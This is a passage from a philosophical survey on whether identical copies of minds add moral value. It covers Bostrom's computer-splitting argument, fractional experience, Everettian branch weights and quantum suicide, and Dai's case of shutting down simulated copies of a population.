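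He also appeals to direct intuition. If Unification were true, he says, your brain might suddenly begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state no other brain had ever been in. It might stop at 10:34, when it reached a sequence of states some other brain had already gone through. This isn't quite fair to Zuboff, who thinks an experience occurs equally in every brain that realizes it, so nobody would black out at 10:34. But even on his view, whether a needle in your finger adds a pain to the world depends on what happens in galaxies that have no causal connection with ours. *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) also lists non-locality as a problem with the idea of a single consciousness in two bodies.

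The computer scientist Bruno Marchal (2008) complained in a mailing-list message, *Re: Bostrom Paper*, that the criteria for identical brains and identical experiences were a bit unclear, but he judged the defense of Duplication valid for anyone who accepts its roughly physicalist background. *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007) likewise holds that an active replica of a brain would have a separate conscious experience, and claims that even the same brain would have a new one if it were stopped and restarted. If so, pausing the simulated town overnight and restarting it would replace everyone in it.

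Recent papers on AI still treat the number of subjects as an open question. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) considers whether a widely used model might support one subject for every active conversation, and *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) asks whether deleting one copy matters if millions of others remain.

### Splitting a computer lengthwise

If one computer has one experience and two computers have two, then turning one computer into two must add the second experience at some point. To find that point, Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. He imagines one made of copper wires, which simulates a mind together with its surroundings, and divides it in stages:

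1. Signals pass along each wire as the program runs.
2. Someone imagines a plane running lengthwise through the wire. No current crosses it.
3. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. Someone cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves far apart.

The same procedure divides the memory registers and logic gates. Adjusting the power supply gives each half the current and voltage that the whole computer had, leaving two complete computers running the same program.

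Imagining a plane can't create a mind, and the final cut only separates two circuits that already work independently. The second experience must therefore begin when the insulation goes in. Since no current was crossing between the halves, the insulation changes only what would happen in other circumstances. Without it, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half. The insulation prevents this, and it also lets the halves take different inputs and work on them separately. Bostrom concludes that counterfactual dependence, meaning what one part would do if another part were different, seems crucial to how many minds there are. He notes that Colin Klein's account, which relies on the dispositions of the parts instead, puts the doubling at the same step.

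This gives an answer to Kent's question about whether one computer could count as several if we imagine its wires split. It is one computer until someone actually insulates the halves. This also means that the operator can't count instances by counting the boxes in the building, since one box could contain two insulated circuits and so two instances of every resident.

Some people will find this hard to accept, because the same current flows through the same copper before and after the insulation goes in, yet if the simulated mind is in agony, there is now twice as much agony. Tim Maudlin had argued in "Computation and Consciousness" (1989) that it is implausible for consciousness to depend on machinery that does nothing during the run, and here idle insulation doubles the amount of consciousness. Someone who agrees with Maudlin could say that only the actual physical activity matters, but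 they would then need a different reason for saying that an undivided wire carries one experience and not two.

Bostrom next considers adding the insulation one component at a time. Doubling a single logic gate adds no experience, because the two outputs merge again before the next gate and a single gate does too little to be conscious. As the insulated stretch grows, it eventually includes enough circuitry, for long enough, that it would have produced some experience on its own. From that point, a fragment of the mind's experience exists twice and the rest exists once. The fragment has two full copies, not a fractional number, though counting only whole minds would leave out the second.

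### Fractions of a mind

The result is different if an extremely thin sheet goes through the whole computer at once and slowly thickens. Bostrom models the leaky sheet as a set of devices, each of which lets a signal across with probability P. At P = 1 there is no barrier, and at P = 0 there are two computers. In between, every device might happen to block its signal for an entire run, although with 1,000 devices and P at 0.9, the chance that they all block at any one moment is 1 in 10^1000. During such a run, the halves would behave exactly like separate computers, but only by luck. If a system must be reliable to some degree to count as running a program, whether the halves are running the program separately is a matter of degree. There might then be, for example, 1.78 experiences.

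The problem also arises for a single computer, so rejecting Duplication doesn't avoid it. An AND gate should output 1 only when both inputs are 1. Suppose each gate in a computer gives the right output 99 per cent of the time. A program that needs 1,000 gate operations will then run perfectly about once in 23,000 tries, since 0.99^1000 is about 0.000043. A perfect run goes through the same states as a run on a reliable machine, but it isn't clear that the computer has run the program.

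For Bostrom, whether a computer with unreliable gates has run a program depends on why the gates are unreliable. Each gate might have a sound core that a chance device sometimes disables. If every core works throughout the run, the computer has run the program. If some cores fail and random outputs happen to supply the right values, it has only mimicked the program. The hard case is a gate that has no sound core, only a 99 per cent disposition to give the right output, because in a perfect run no such gate has failed but none was fully reliable.

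The gates' reliability can be lowered gradually from 99 per cent until their outputs are pure noise. Among the runs that still come out right, those at 99 per cent produce an experience, since real hardware is never perfectly reliable either, and those at pure noise produce none. The experience can't disappear piece by piece, because all its parts depend on equally unreliable gates. It must therefore either stop suddenly at some level of reliability, which Bostrom rejects as arbitrary, or decline smoothly in quantity, which allows for 0.85 of a stream.

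The 0.85 is only an illustration, because Bostrom offers no formula for deriving a quantity from the reliability of the parts. Anyone who wants to multiply welfare by quantity has to find the number some other way. The number is also a quantity rather than a probability, so 0.85 of a mind is certainly there, whereas an 85 per cent chance of a mind leaves a 15 per cent chance that nobody is there.

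One could instead say that it is indeterminate whether the middle cases contain an experience. Baldness has no sharp boundary either, but nobody infers that a room could contain 0.85 of a bald man. Bostrom replies that we could then refine our concept of a mind to allow fractions, since the old concept was too blunt for such cases. These cases might become important if someone builds such machines and has to decide how to treat them. On this reading, though, counting fractions of a mind is partly a decision about how to use a word, so the smooth decline is weaker evidence about value.

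The mind on the unreliable computer notices nothing. Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment from David Chalmers, in which silicon chips replace a man's neurons one by one and do exactly the same job. If the man's experience faded, he might see tepid pink while still insisting that he saw bright red. Chalmers thinks that a rational, attentive person couldn't be so badly wrong, and infers that the silicon brain has the same experiences as the original. In John Searle's version, the man goes blind and hears his own voice say, against his will, that he sees a red object. Bostrom adds the possibility that the man still sees bright red and is wrong about nothing, but the quantity of his experience shrinks. This possibility undermines Chalmers's argument without showing that its conclusion is false.

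When a pain shrinks in this way, there is less of it in the sense that one headache is less than two, but it is no milder. Bostrom suggests that the subject may come in fractions too. Such a change could matter even though introspection could never detect it, just as other people's headaches matter even though nobody can tell by introspection how many people have them.

### From quantity to value

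None of this proves the additive view, on which the value of an experience is proportional to its quantity. Dai, whom Bostrom thanks in his acknowledgments, pointed out this gap when a commenter under *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* brought up the paper. Many people would accept the loss of some exact copies as long as one survived. Dai asked whether they must partly believe in Unification or might also hold an ethical view on which two identical streams of experience are not twice as valuable as one.

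The forum post *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?* has the same difficulty. Its author compares one simulation of himself running for 100 years with two identical ones. He accepts that the two would have separate experiences, but finds that this doesn't settle whether he should pay more for two. *duplicating universe* (2015), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, imagines a god who reaches the end, declares that it was good and calls for a replay. Everything happens twice on both of the views the post considers, but the replay doubles the world's goodness on what it calls the summative view and adds nothing on the indifference view.

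How strongly the torture example supports the additive view depends on how it is read. Bostrom denies that a distant copy would cancel the wrong or even reduce it. If the copy merely fails to cancel it, each instance adds something bad, which the diminishing view also accepts. If copies elsewhere make no difference to how bad this torture is, every further unit of pain adds the same amount, and the additive view follows. But a defender of diminishing value won't grant that premise, since it is the additive view applied to a single case. The wrongness could also stay constant while the badness doesn't, because a torturer violates the victim's rights however many copies the victim has.

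The example is also about pain, whereas the residents of the town have good lives. Someone can think that a second agony is as bad as the first and still doubt that a second identical vacation is as good. A related dispute concerns repetition within one life. The philosopher Ben Bramble holds that purely repetitious pleasures add nothing to how well a life goes. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) argues that he must either accept a deeply implausible asymmetry between pleasures and pains or allow that eternal pleasure can be just as good for someone as eternal suffering. The diminishing view of copies has a similar problem. If it discounts pain as steeply as pleasure, the billionth tortured copy may hardly matter, and if it discounts only pleasure, its defenders must explain why the two differ.

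An infinite universe supports the additive view more strongly than Bostrom claims. Under the square-root rule, ending 10 instances out of a large total M is a loss of about 5/√M, which shrinks to zero as M grows. In an infinite universe, a square-root rule that counts every copy everywhere therefore makes our acts as pointless as Unification does. Defenders of diminishing value can respond by discounting only for nearby copies, and one comment under *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* suggests that people's intuitions about copies stop at some distance. Defenders would then have to explain how near a copy must be and why distance should affect what an experience is worth.

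The temperature argument gives much less support, because it uses only proportions of observers. If one observer in a million misreads the temperature, duplicating every observer gives two in two million, and the evidence is as good as before. The inference would work just as well if the second million observers had no value.

The additive view and the square-root rule can both accommodate fractional quantities of experience. If a lone machine produces 0.25 of a stream, its future is worth a quarter as much as a full one on the additive view and half as much under the square-root rule. Fractions are harder to reconcile with Unification, which allows at most one experience of each kind. If a hundred machines each produced half of the same stream and the halves added up, they would yield fifty streams, exceeding that limit. If the halves didn't add up, all hundred machines together would produce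 only half an experience.

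## Caring about quantum branches in proportion to their weight, 1998 to 2010

Bostrom had no formula for how much experience an unreliable computer produces. Quantum mechanics has a number that might serve a similar purpose, if one interpretation of the theory is right. In 1957, the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that the Schrödinger equation, which describes how quantum systems such as atoms change, applies to everything at all times, including laboratories and the people in them. The equation typically turns a measurement into a superposition, a state containing every possible outcome. Textbook theory adds that this state collapses at random to a single outcome. Everett dropped the collapse, so in his theory every outcome happens.

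Suppose a physicist called Alice measures the spin of an atom, which can come out up or down. Afterwards, one part of the quantum state contains an instrument that reads "up" and an Alice who sees that reading, and another contains an instrument that reads "down" and an Alice who sees that. These parts are called branches. Air, light and everything else around the instrument soon become entangled with the result. This process, called decoherence, in practice stops the branches from affecting each other, so each looks like an ordinary world from inside.

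A branch's weight is its squared amplitude, so amplitudes of 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down give weights of 0.36 and 0.64. When a branch splits again, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one. In the textbook theory, 0.64 is the probability that Alice will see "down". In Everett's theory, one Alice is certain to see "down" and another "up", so it isn't obvious what 0.64 could be the probability of.

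In a 1998 paper, the physicist Lev Vaidman used the number to set how much we should care about each world. He called a world's weight its *measure of existence* and proposed that we care about all the worlds ours splits into in proportion to it. Someone who follows this rule will make the same bets as someone who thinks that only one outcome will happen and treats the weights as probabilities. Vaidman also remarked that nobody directly experiences their measure. The Alice with a weight of 0.36 feels no fainter than the other one, just as the mind on Bostrom's unreliable computer notices nothing missing, so if weight matters, it can't be because life in a low-weight branch feels different.

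### Concern without uncertainty

We usually give unlikely outcomes little thought because they probably won't happen. Some Everettians, the supporters of Everett's theory, tried to keep this reason for discounting unlikely outcomes. In 1998, the philosopher Simon Saunders argued that Alice should expect to become exactly one of her successors, without knowing which. He reasoned that she shouldn't expect oblivion, because having two successors isn't dying, and that she can't expect to see both results together, because neither successor does.

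Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, rejects this argument. She says that to be uncertain, Alice would have to think there was some fact she didn't know. But Alice knows that one successor will see "up" and the other "down", and that each will be connected to her as people normally are to their earlier selves. There is no further fact about which of them is really her. Asking which result she will see is a bad question, like asking where an electron is when it has no definite position, and being unable to answer it isn't ignorance.

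Greaves accepts that once the branches have split, an Alice who hasn't yet looked at the dial is uncertain which branch she is in. Before the split, Alice could plan on the basis of this later uncertainty, but that would obscure her real reason for planning, which is that she cares about both successors. Greaves takes this idea from Parfit's account of what matters in survival. Everettians consider many successors because all of them will be real, whereas in a single world we consider many possible successors because we don't know which one will be real.

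The agent still has to weigh one successor against another. In one of her examples, he must decide whether to sign a form before a spin measurement. If he signs, his spin-up successor will be force-fed olives, which he hates, and his spin-down successor will get chocolate. If he doesn't sign, neither will be fed. Let chocolate be worth 1, olives −1 and nothing 0. With Alice's weights, signing is worth 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so he should sign. The weights here are a *caring measure*, meaning how much he cares about each successor, and he can use them without being uncertain about anything.

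Only relative weights affect his choice. If his branch has a weight of one in a billion before the measurement, the stakes of signing shrink by that factor, but so do the stakes of everything else he could do. The tiny weight of our branch is therefore no reason to think that killing someone in it matters less relative to our other choices.

David Deutsch and David Wallace had tried to prove that rational agents must care about branches in proportion to their weight. Their argument begins with branches of equal weight, which by symmetry should get equal concern. If two outcomes instead have weights of 1/3 and 2/3, a suitable measuring procedure can divide the heavier one between two branches of 1/3 each, which makes three equal branches. The agent should give each branch a third of his concern, so the original outcomes get 1/3 and 2/3. Deutsch and Wallace then assume that it doesn't matter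 how someone carries out a measurement, so the same answer must hold for a simpler procedure that produces only two branches.

Greaves regards that last assumption as the weak point. Someone who thinks equally real successors deserve equal concern will care whether there are two or three of them, and insisting that he shouldn't begs the question.

But she thinks equal concern fails for another reason, which is that the number of branches isn't well defined. Decoherence only roughly fixes where one branch ends and the next begins. Dividing the quantum state slightly differently can change the count enormously while barely changing the total weight of each outcome. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, points out that heat, air pressure and scattered light all involve branching, and that simply opening the laboratory door produces countless branches.

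Greaves concludes that the weight rule is close to primitive. Rational Everettians simply should care about their successors in proportion to weight, and no other systematic rule seems plausible to her. She compares this with self-interest. Someone who thinks a person is only a series of connected stages can't say why he should care about the later stages, except that this is what self-interest is. Evolution may explain this concern, since creatures without it tended to die out. But creatures that ignore branch weight die out only in heavy branches, which won't bother anyone who doesn't already care about weight. Greaves admits this but thinks it undermines the rule no more than the parallel point undermines self-interest. She suggests we may also say there is more of a heavier successor, as long as we don't say a lighter one is less real.

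### Legless at Bondi

In *Decisions, Decisions* (2018), which grew out of a 2007 conference talk, Price begins by noting that people make decisions about whatever they care about, not just their own future experiences. Someone on their deathbed, for example, can choose what will be best for a group of children without expecting to see the result. If weight is a proper discount on concern, it should therefore apply to everyone in later branches, including strangers, which makes the caring measure relevant to killing other people.

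Price then imagines that a shark bites off his right leg at Bondi Beach. A hospital offers to make a reversed copy of his left leg and attach it where the right one was. There is a small risk that he will lose the left leg too or die under the anesthetic, but it seems rational to agree. On the way to the clinic, he learns that the surgeons will make a reversed copy of his whole body, remove its good right leg and attach that leg to him. The copy will wake up in another ward with no legs. When the copy complains, the staff will hand him the consent form, on which "he" accepted the risk of losing both legs.

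Price is much less happy about this operation, even if he can be certain that he will be the one with two legs. Learning that the other ward is in a branch with very low weight doesn't help. In the ordinary operation, he could ignore the possible version of himself who loses both legs because that man almost certainly won't exist. According to Price, low probability justifies low concern because probability measures our confidence about what is real, and we have no duty of care to someone who never exists.

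Everettians have no such doubt about the man in the other ward. If the pleasure of people in a heavy branch requires pain in a light one, that pain is still real. Low weight could justify caring less about it only if it had the same moral effect as doubt about whether the victim exists, even though everyone is certain that he does. Saying that there is "less of" him doesn't satisfy Price, who can't see why concern for someone's welfare should depend on how much of him there is rather than on whether he is real.

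Defenders of the additive view can say of copies that two people having headaches is worse than one person having a headache. But the number of branches isn't well defined, so a lighter branch doesn't contain fewer headaches in any ordinary sense. To extend the view to branches, its defenders need a further argument that weight is a quantity of experience.

On the other hand, ignoring weight would make it very hard to choose between acts. In Everett's picture, a woman who drives carefully to work has some successors who kill a child because a tire bursts, and the child's death in those branches is as real as any other. If the branches' low weight doesn't count, careful and reckless driving both have real victims, and it is hard to say what makes reckless driving worse. Price describes a similar view, on which every outcome that occurs has the same kind of claim to be considered and none has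 a numerical weight. This avoids counting branches, but it gives the driver no guidance. Price admits that his alternatives do little to avert the threat that there is no rational way to choose in such a world.

His other main objection is to adding up gains and losses at all. An Everettian's choices affect a group of people spread across many branches, and in a weighted sum, enough small gains can always outweigh one person's terrible loss. Most people reject this kind of trade in a single world. They think it wrong to push a man off a bridge into the path of a runaway tram, even to save several passengers. Everettians might similarly refuse to let anyone fall below some minimum for the sake of modest benefits to others. They might accept unequal good luck more readily, for example by buying lottery tickets so that one successor will be rich while the rest lose a few dollars.

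Such preferences may violate the axioms that Deutsch and Wallace rely on, but Price doesn't think that makes them unreasonable. He gives the example of a parent who could leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 each to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The unequal will leaves six children better off and none worse off, but many people would think it worse because it is unfair. In a branching world all the outcomes are real, rather than just one, so people can have preferences about the whole set, and maximizing the weighted sum is only one such preference.

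### "All of them are me"

Price reports a reply that Greaves made in a 2007 panel discussion. She said that an Everettian's choices and problems of fair distribution both involve many recipients. But all of an Everettian's successors are "me", as are all the possible futures of an ordinary gambler, whereas those competing for a share of some good are different people. She suggested that this is why weighted sums suit branching even if they don't suit distributive justice.

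Price answers that this gives the self the wrong role. The only "me" that matters in decision theory is the person making the choice, who may or may not care about later versions of himself. In the hospital case, both patients can equally claim to remember signing the form, yet Price still finds the trade objectionable.

Even if Greaves is right about choices that affect only oneself, her reply can't justify killing other people. Suppose a factory owner can run a machine that will kill a worker in branches with a total weight of 0.01 and make the owner richer in all the others. The worker who dies isn't one of the owner's successors, so the owner can't justify the death as a loss he accepts for himself. If he replies that all the worker's successors are the same worker, that at most makes it a trade within the worker's life, which the worker should decide whether to accept. The worker also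 gets none of the profit, so no single life contains both the loss and the gain.

### What kind of "more" is weight?

In *One world versus many*, a chapter first published in a 2010 collection alongside Price's, Kent (2013) invents simpler universes with branches. Advanced beings simulate a world containing a machine with a red button. Whenever someone presses the button, the beings delete the simulation and start new ones from the same state, except that the machine has printed 0 in some and 1 in others. The inhabitants believe that outcome 0 has weight 3/4 and outcome 1 has weight 1/4.

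Kent gives several accounts of what the beings might be doing. They might run three identical simulations with outcome 0 for each one with outcome 1. They might run only one of each, but make every sensation three times as intense after a 0. Or they might run one of each and write the weights in the sky. An inhabitant who knew about the extra copies or the extra intensity would have some reason to care three times as much about outcome 0, but the numbers in the sky would give no reason at all. So a theory can attach weights to branches without giving anyone a reason to care about them. (Even a good reason to care more about a branch, Kent adds, isn't yet a reason to think we are more likely to find ourselves in it.)

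Quantum amplitudes govern how parts of the quantum state interfere with one another, so they are more than abstract numbers. But this physical role doesn't show that a death in a high-weight branch is worse than a death in a low-weight one.

The philosopher David Albert made a related objection in his chapter of the same collection, "Probability in the Everett Picture". If Alice should care more about a successor with greater quantum weight because there is more of her, she might as well care about her successors in proportion to how fat they are, since there is more of a fat person too. Albert means this rule to be silly, and his challenge is to explain why quantum weight is a better kind of "more" than fatness.

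Part of the answer is that splitting a branch divides its quantum weight but not the body weight of the person in it. Suppose two branches of equal quantum weight contain successors who weigh 60 and 90 kilograms. The fatness rule, which goes by body weight, gives them 40 and 60 per cent of our concern. If some irrelevant event splits the thin man's branch in two, there are now two men of 60 kilograms and one of 90, so the thin men's share rises to 120/210, or about 57 per cent. Their share by quantum weight remains one half. But a rule could also set concern by multiplying each successor's quantum weight by his body weight, and the thin men's share would then be 40 per cent both before and after the split. So the requirement that irrelevant splits make no difference rules out the pure fatness rule but not every silly rule.

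Saunders thinks critics such as Albert, Kent and Price ask too much of the Deutsch–Wallace proof by treating it in isolation. In his view, branch weights deserve to be called probabilities because they do everything else we expect chances to do. For example, the branches in which experiments give misleading statistics have a tiny total weight after many trials. Saunders also thinks Everettians should act much as uncertain people do. If ruin will happen in only one of two branches, we can't prepare exclusively for both, so the rational policy is to take out insurance and move some resources to the branch that will need them.

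If Saunders is right, killing someone in branches with a total weight of 0.01 is morally like imposing a 1 per cent risk of death. That would fit ordinary judgments about driving. But Saunders grants that the proof appeals to normative judgments at crucial points, including the judgment that agents shouldn't care about branching as such. Price can accept the mathematics and still reject one of these judgments.

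### A device that kills in most branches

Quantum suicide is a thought experiment that tests these ideas about weight. A device measures an atom and instantly kills the person attached to it in branches with a total weight of 0.99. In the remaining branches, which have a total weight of 0.01, it does nothing. If we care about successors in proportion to their weight, using the device is almost as bad as certain death, because it eliminates 99% of the person's future by weight.

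Some people think only surviving successors should count, because nobody can experience being dead. On this view, the person should expect to find themselves alive, and the device does them no harm. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a recent paper, calls people who hold this view immortalists and names the physicist Max Tegmark as one. Their opponents, whom it calls mortalists, include Wallace, the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosopher David Papineau.

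Survivor-only concern gives the same numbers as Unification, but for a different reason. Unification relies on an exact copy already having the same experience. In quantum suicide, the branches where the person dies would otherwise have contained many experiences that needn't occur in the branch where the person survives.

Adding a reward shows how much the choice depends on the rule. Suppose a person who refuses the device has a life worth 1 in every branch. If they accept, death is worth 0, and life is worth 10 in any branch where they survive. The table compares survivor-only concern with four of the rules on Kent's list. In the last column, the device kills the person in branches with only 0.01 of the total weight.

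| What the person tries to maximize | Device kills in 0.99 | Device kills in 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Average welfare by weight | Refuse (0.1 against 1) | Accept (9.9 against 1) |
| Welfare of the worst-off successor | Refuse | Refuse |
| Welfare of the best-off successor | Accept | Accept |
| Welfare of the median successor by weight | Refuse | Accept |
| Average welfare of survivors | Accept | Accept |

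Kent argues that each rule on his list has a coherent motive, and that it is dogma to call every rule except the weighted average irrational. He acknowledges that some of them behave oddly over time. For example, a man who cares about his median successor might be offered money for every second he stands in a field of radiation, where each second kills him in a thousandth of the remaining weight. He will accept for one second, and then for each further second as it is offered, because his median successor at the end of that second will be alive and richer. But he will refuse to commit himself for an hour, because after 3,600 seconds only about 2.7 per cent of the weight would remain and his median successor would be dead.

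Focusing on the worst-off successor doesn't get rid of weight either. A person who refuses the device will still die in some branches from a stroke or a falling roof tile. Death is then the worst outcome of both choices, so the two are tied. Kent's version of the rule breaks such ties by the weight of the worst outcome, so the person should refuse the device, because accepting it gives death more weight. A person who cares only about the best-off successor will risk anything if some branch contains a big enough prize.

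### Why not count only the survivors?

Carroll objects that the branches where a person dies are as much a part of their future as the branches where they survive. After the split, one successor's survival doesn't compensate those who die in other branches. Papineau argues that immortalists rescale the weights too early. A survivor can treat her survival as certain once the device has operated, but before that, the branch where she survives has a weight of only 0.01.

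*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* answers that all the outcomes happen, so how weights should guide our expectations is what's in dispute. Immortalists are asking what their successors will experience, given that they will have some, so branches without successors are irrelevant. Similarly, people who wonder what home they could give a child, if they had one, can ignore the futures in which they stay childless. The Deutsch–Wallace proof doesn't help, because it starts from a set of outcomes that the agent values, and immortalists deny that oblivion belongs in that set when only their own experience is at stake. Wallace doesn't claim to have a decisive argument against them.

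The comparison with children also shows that the conditional question leaves out the alternative to using the device. A couple who know what home a child would have must still compare that future with a childless one before deciding whether to have a child. Similarly, the person considering the device must compare using it with not using it. If they don't use it, they will have living successors in all the branches where it would have killed them. On Nagel's deprivation account, using the device deprives them of the life they would have had there. This doesn't refute the immortalists, who can reply that an unlived branch is no loss to someone who continues elsewhere, but their reply is a claim about value that nothing in the physics supports.

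Survivor-only concern also has the fault of being discontinuous. It treats a surviving weight of 0.5, 0.01 or one in a trillion as full survival, but a weight of exactly zero as death. One of Saunders's objections to branch counting is similar: the tiniest change in an amplitude can change the count drastically, while quantum theory depends on continuity.

The rule also makes injuries seem far more important than deaths. Suppose the device leaves the person badly wounded in a tenth of the branches where it fails to kill. These branches have a total weight of 0.001, so by weight the injuries matter little compared with the deaths. If only survivors count, one successor in ten is wounded, and these injuries are the only thing wrong with the device. Any delay before death matters too, because a successor who has a minute to realize he is dying is alive for that minute. *The Costs of Rejecting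 Quantum Immortality* covers only cases with no delay, such as a change in the vacuum of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everyone before they could see it coming.

The paper concludes that if opponents of survivor-only concern believe in the quantum state and little else, they must either add some deeper fact about identity or value to their theory or accept that there is no objective answer.

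### A device under a whole town

Now suppose someone secretly connects the device to a town of 1,000 people. In branches with a total weight of 0.99, everyone dies at once, and in the rest nobody is hurt. If branches count in proportion to their weight, the loss is 990 futures, but if each resident counts only the branches in which they survive, nobody loses anything.

Survivor-only concern doesn't excuse the person who turns the device on. They are outside the town and survive in every branch, so they have no reason to leave any branch out. In branches with 0.99 of the weight, their successors will find 1,000 bodies. The immortalist position in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* doesn't extend to this case, because it covers only the value that people get from their own experience. The paper sets aside other things they may care about, especially the deaths of people they love.

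If the killer argued from the victims' point of view that each of them will survive somewhere, the argument would excuse far too much. In a note, Price observes that any intention has a small chance of failing, so in Everett's world some of the agent's successors don't carry it out. In some branches the gun jams or the poisoner drops the glass, so almost every murder victim has successors who escape. If their survival cancelled the loss, hardly any victim would lose anything by being murdered.

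Weight-proportional concern avoids this result, but a sum over individual futures misses some of what happens to a population. Suppose each of the 1,000 residents has a separate device that kills independently of the others. The loss is again 990 futures, but a typical branch now has about ten survivors. Branches with no survivors have a total weight of about 0.00004, and those in which everyone survives have a total weight of 10^−2000. With a single device, the whole town survives in 0.01 of the weight, with its families, language and school intact, and no one survives in the rest.

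With separate devices, a few bereaved people survive in almost every branch, but the town hardly ever survives as a community. Survivor-only concern can account for some of this difference, because a resident who expects to survive should also expect to lose nearly everyone they know. If we care about grief, friendships and shared projects in proportion to weight, we have to count them separately, as features of each branch.

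## Shutting down some copies of a population, 2009 to 2013

Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* presents a choice between saving one copy of a population for certain and gambling on saving them all. A powerful being called Omega, a stock figure in thought experiments, tells you that all of humanity lives in a simulation. A hundred copies of the simulation run in different parts of the universe and will stay identical until the universe ends. The organization that pays for the servers has almost run out of money, and it has two options. Option A is to shut down 99 copies and keep one running permanently. Option B is to stake the remaining money on a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 copies and a 99 per cent chance of losing every one. The organization is utilitarian and indifferent between the two, so Omega lets you decide.

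Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would. He attributes this to an intuition he calls "identical copy immortality", that extra exact copies of him add little value and that destroying some of them removes little value as long as one lives on. He sees the same intuition when people imagine a misguided AI filling the universe with copies of a single blissful mind and feel that the AI has achieved very little.

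The case came out of Dai's question about whether individuals should be valued independently of each other, as possible outcomes are. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Utilitarians also add up the welfare of individuals. If both sums treat their items independently, a 1 per cent chance of 100 copies is worth exactly as much as one copy for certain. Dai's preference for A suggested to him that individuals shouldn't be valued independently.

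The table gives the expected value of the copies that survive under each rule. The last two columns cover a variant that one commenter proposed, in which somebody richer runs 50 more copies whose future is secure.

| Rule | A | B | A, with 50 safe copies | B, with 50 safe copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 51 | 51 |
| Fraction (share of the original total) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
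| Unification | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Diminishing (square root) | 1 | 0.1 | 7.14 | 7.12 |

Unification and the square-root rule both favor A. The fraction view explains Dai's preference no better than the additive view does, because a guaranteed hundredth of the total is worth the same as a 1 per cent chance of the whole. Its defenders could recalculate the shares after the shutdown. The surviving copy would then hold all of its residents' measure, and A would be worth 1 and the alternative 0.01. But shutting down the other 99 copies would then count as no loss, so the defenders would in effect have adopted Unification's figures.

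### Other reasons to prefer A

A preference for A may not reflect a judgment about what copies are worth. One commenter attributed it to self-interest, since people care more about their own survival than about the survival of a perfect copy. But a resident's own instance has a 1 per cent chance of surviving under either option, so caring only about that instance gives her no reason to prefer A. Another commenter used this tie to argue for A. The chance that some copy survives is 100 per cent under A and 1 per cent under B, so anyone who thinks a surviving copy might have some value can choose A without reducing their own instance's chance of survival.

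That argument only works if nothing counts in favor of B. Thirteen years later, a reader wrote that B was obviously the right choice because 99 copies are certain to die under A, while there is a chance that nobody will die under B. The reader also found it nobler for all the copies to face the gamble together than for each to hope to be the survivor.

A third explanation is risk aversion. Many people would rather have something for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred times as much. A commenter replied that people avoid risks with money because their first $100 does more for them than their last. Applied to copies, this explanation works only if later copies are worth less, which is what it was supposed to explain. Someone could still dislike risk for its own sake. We can test for this by replacing the copies with simulations of 100 different populations, each with its own people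 and history. The two options then score equally under all four rules. If someone still wants to save one population for certain, their reason must be unrelated to copies, such as a dread of losing everything. Many people probably would, so the preference for A is fairly weak evidence that copies have diminishing value.

The commenter who added the 50 safe copies distrusts the intuition because it evolved in a world where nobody could copy people. He thinks indifference between A and B looks more reasonable with the safe copies in place. The square-root rule gives nearly the same result, since the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.9 to about 0.02. He also argues that if reality is large enough, some copies of our universe will survive whatever the organization does, so we should be indifferent in the original case too.

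To check that this doesn't excuse too much, he adds an option C, which is to turn off all the servers and spend the money on a good time. He still prefers both A and B to C, and concludes that indifference between A and B is counterintuitive but not wrong. His test counts much more against Unification than against the additive view. If 50 copies are safe elsewhere, C is worth 50 on the additive view, which is one less than A or B. Under Unification, all three options are worth 1, so there is no reason to prefer A or B to C.

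Dai offered no solution in 2009. He saw survival in other quantum branches and in other possible worlds as special cases of the same problem. But he noticed that the intuition is weaker for branches and weaker still for possible worlds, and he had no theory of why. In November 2025, he linked to the case again in a list of problems, mostly related to AI risk, that he had tried to help other people see.

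### How much labor is a copy worth?

In June 2010, a poll on the LessWrong forum asked readers how long they would dig a trench with a pickaxe, under a harsh taskmaster, to create an extra copy of themselves. The copy would live in a separate world and never interact with them. The poll covered copies that stay identical forever and "statistically identical" ones, which have the same possible futures with the same probabilities but may turn out differently. Three days later, *MWI, copies and probability* (Roko, 2010) reported an "overwhelming opinion" that neither kind was of much value.

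A few readers disagreed. One would have dug for a day to get a first copy and perhaps two more hours to get a second, and then stopped, though his reason was that he didn't know how the multiverse worked and would find a spare copy vaguely reassuring. Another reader valued his copies' lives as much as his own, and would have dug for as many years to create one as to save his own life.

We can learn little from the poll about how most people would judge the operator. Roko reported the result without figures, and the voters were volunteers from one forum. They couldn't answer that making a copy would be bad, and at least one of them voted before noticing that the copies wouldn't interact. Above all, Roko asked about creating copies of oneself. Many people who see no great value in creating an extra happy person still think it terrible to kill one, so someone could refuse to dig for five minutes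 to create a copy and still object to switching off the ten machines.

Roko thought the voters were inconsistent. Suppose someone throws a grenade with a quantum detonator at a voter who doesn't value copies. In branches with half the total weight, he dies instantly, and in the rest he gets $100. A survivor who doesn't care about versions of himself elsewhere should be grateful and ask for another grenade. Roko concluded that physics gives us a strong reason to care about our copies.

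A commenter on *MWI, copies and probability* answered that an ordinary random detonator would upset him just as much, although it would create no copies. On this reading, he refuses the grenade because he doesn't want to die. Dai reduced the puzzle to three claims that can't all be true:

- We value extra copies of ourselves in other quantum branches.
- We don't value extra copies that are merely somewhere else in space, as long as they aren't too far away.
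- We ought to value both kinds in the same way.

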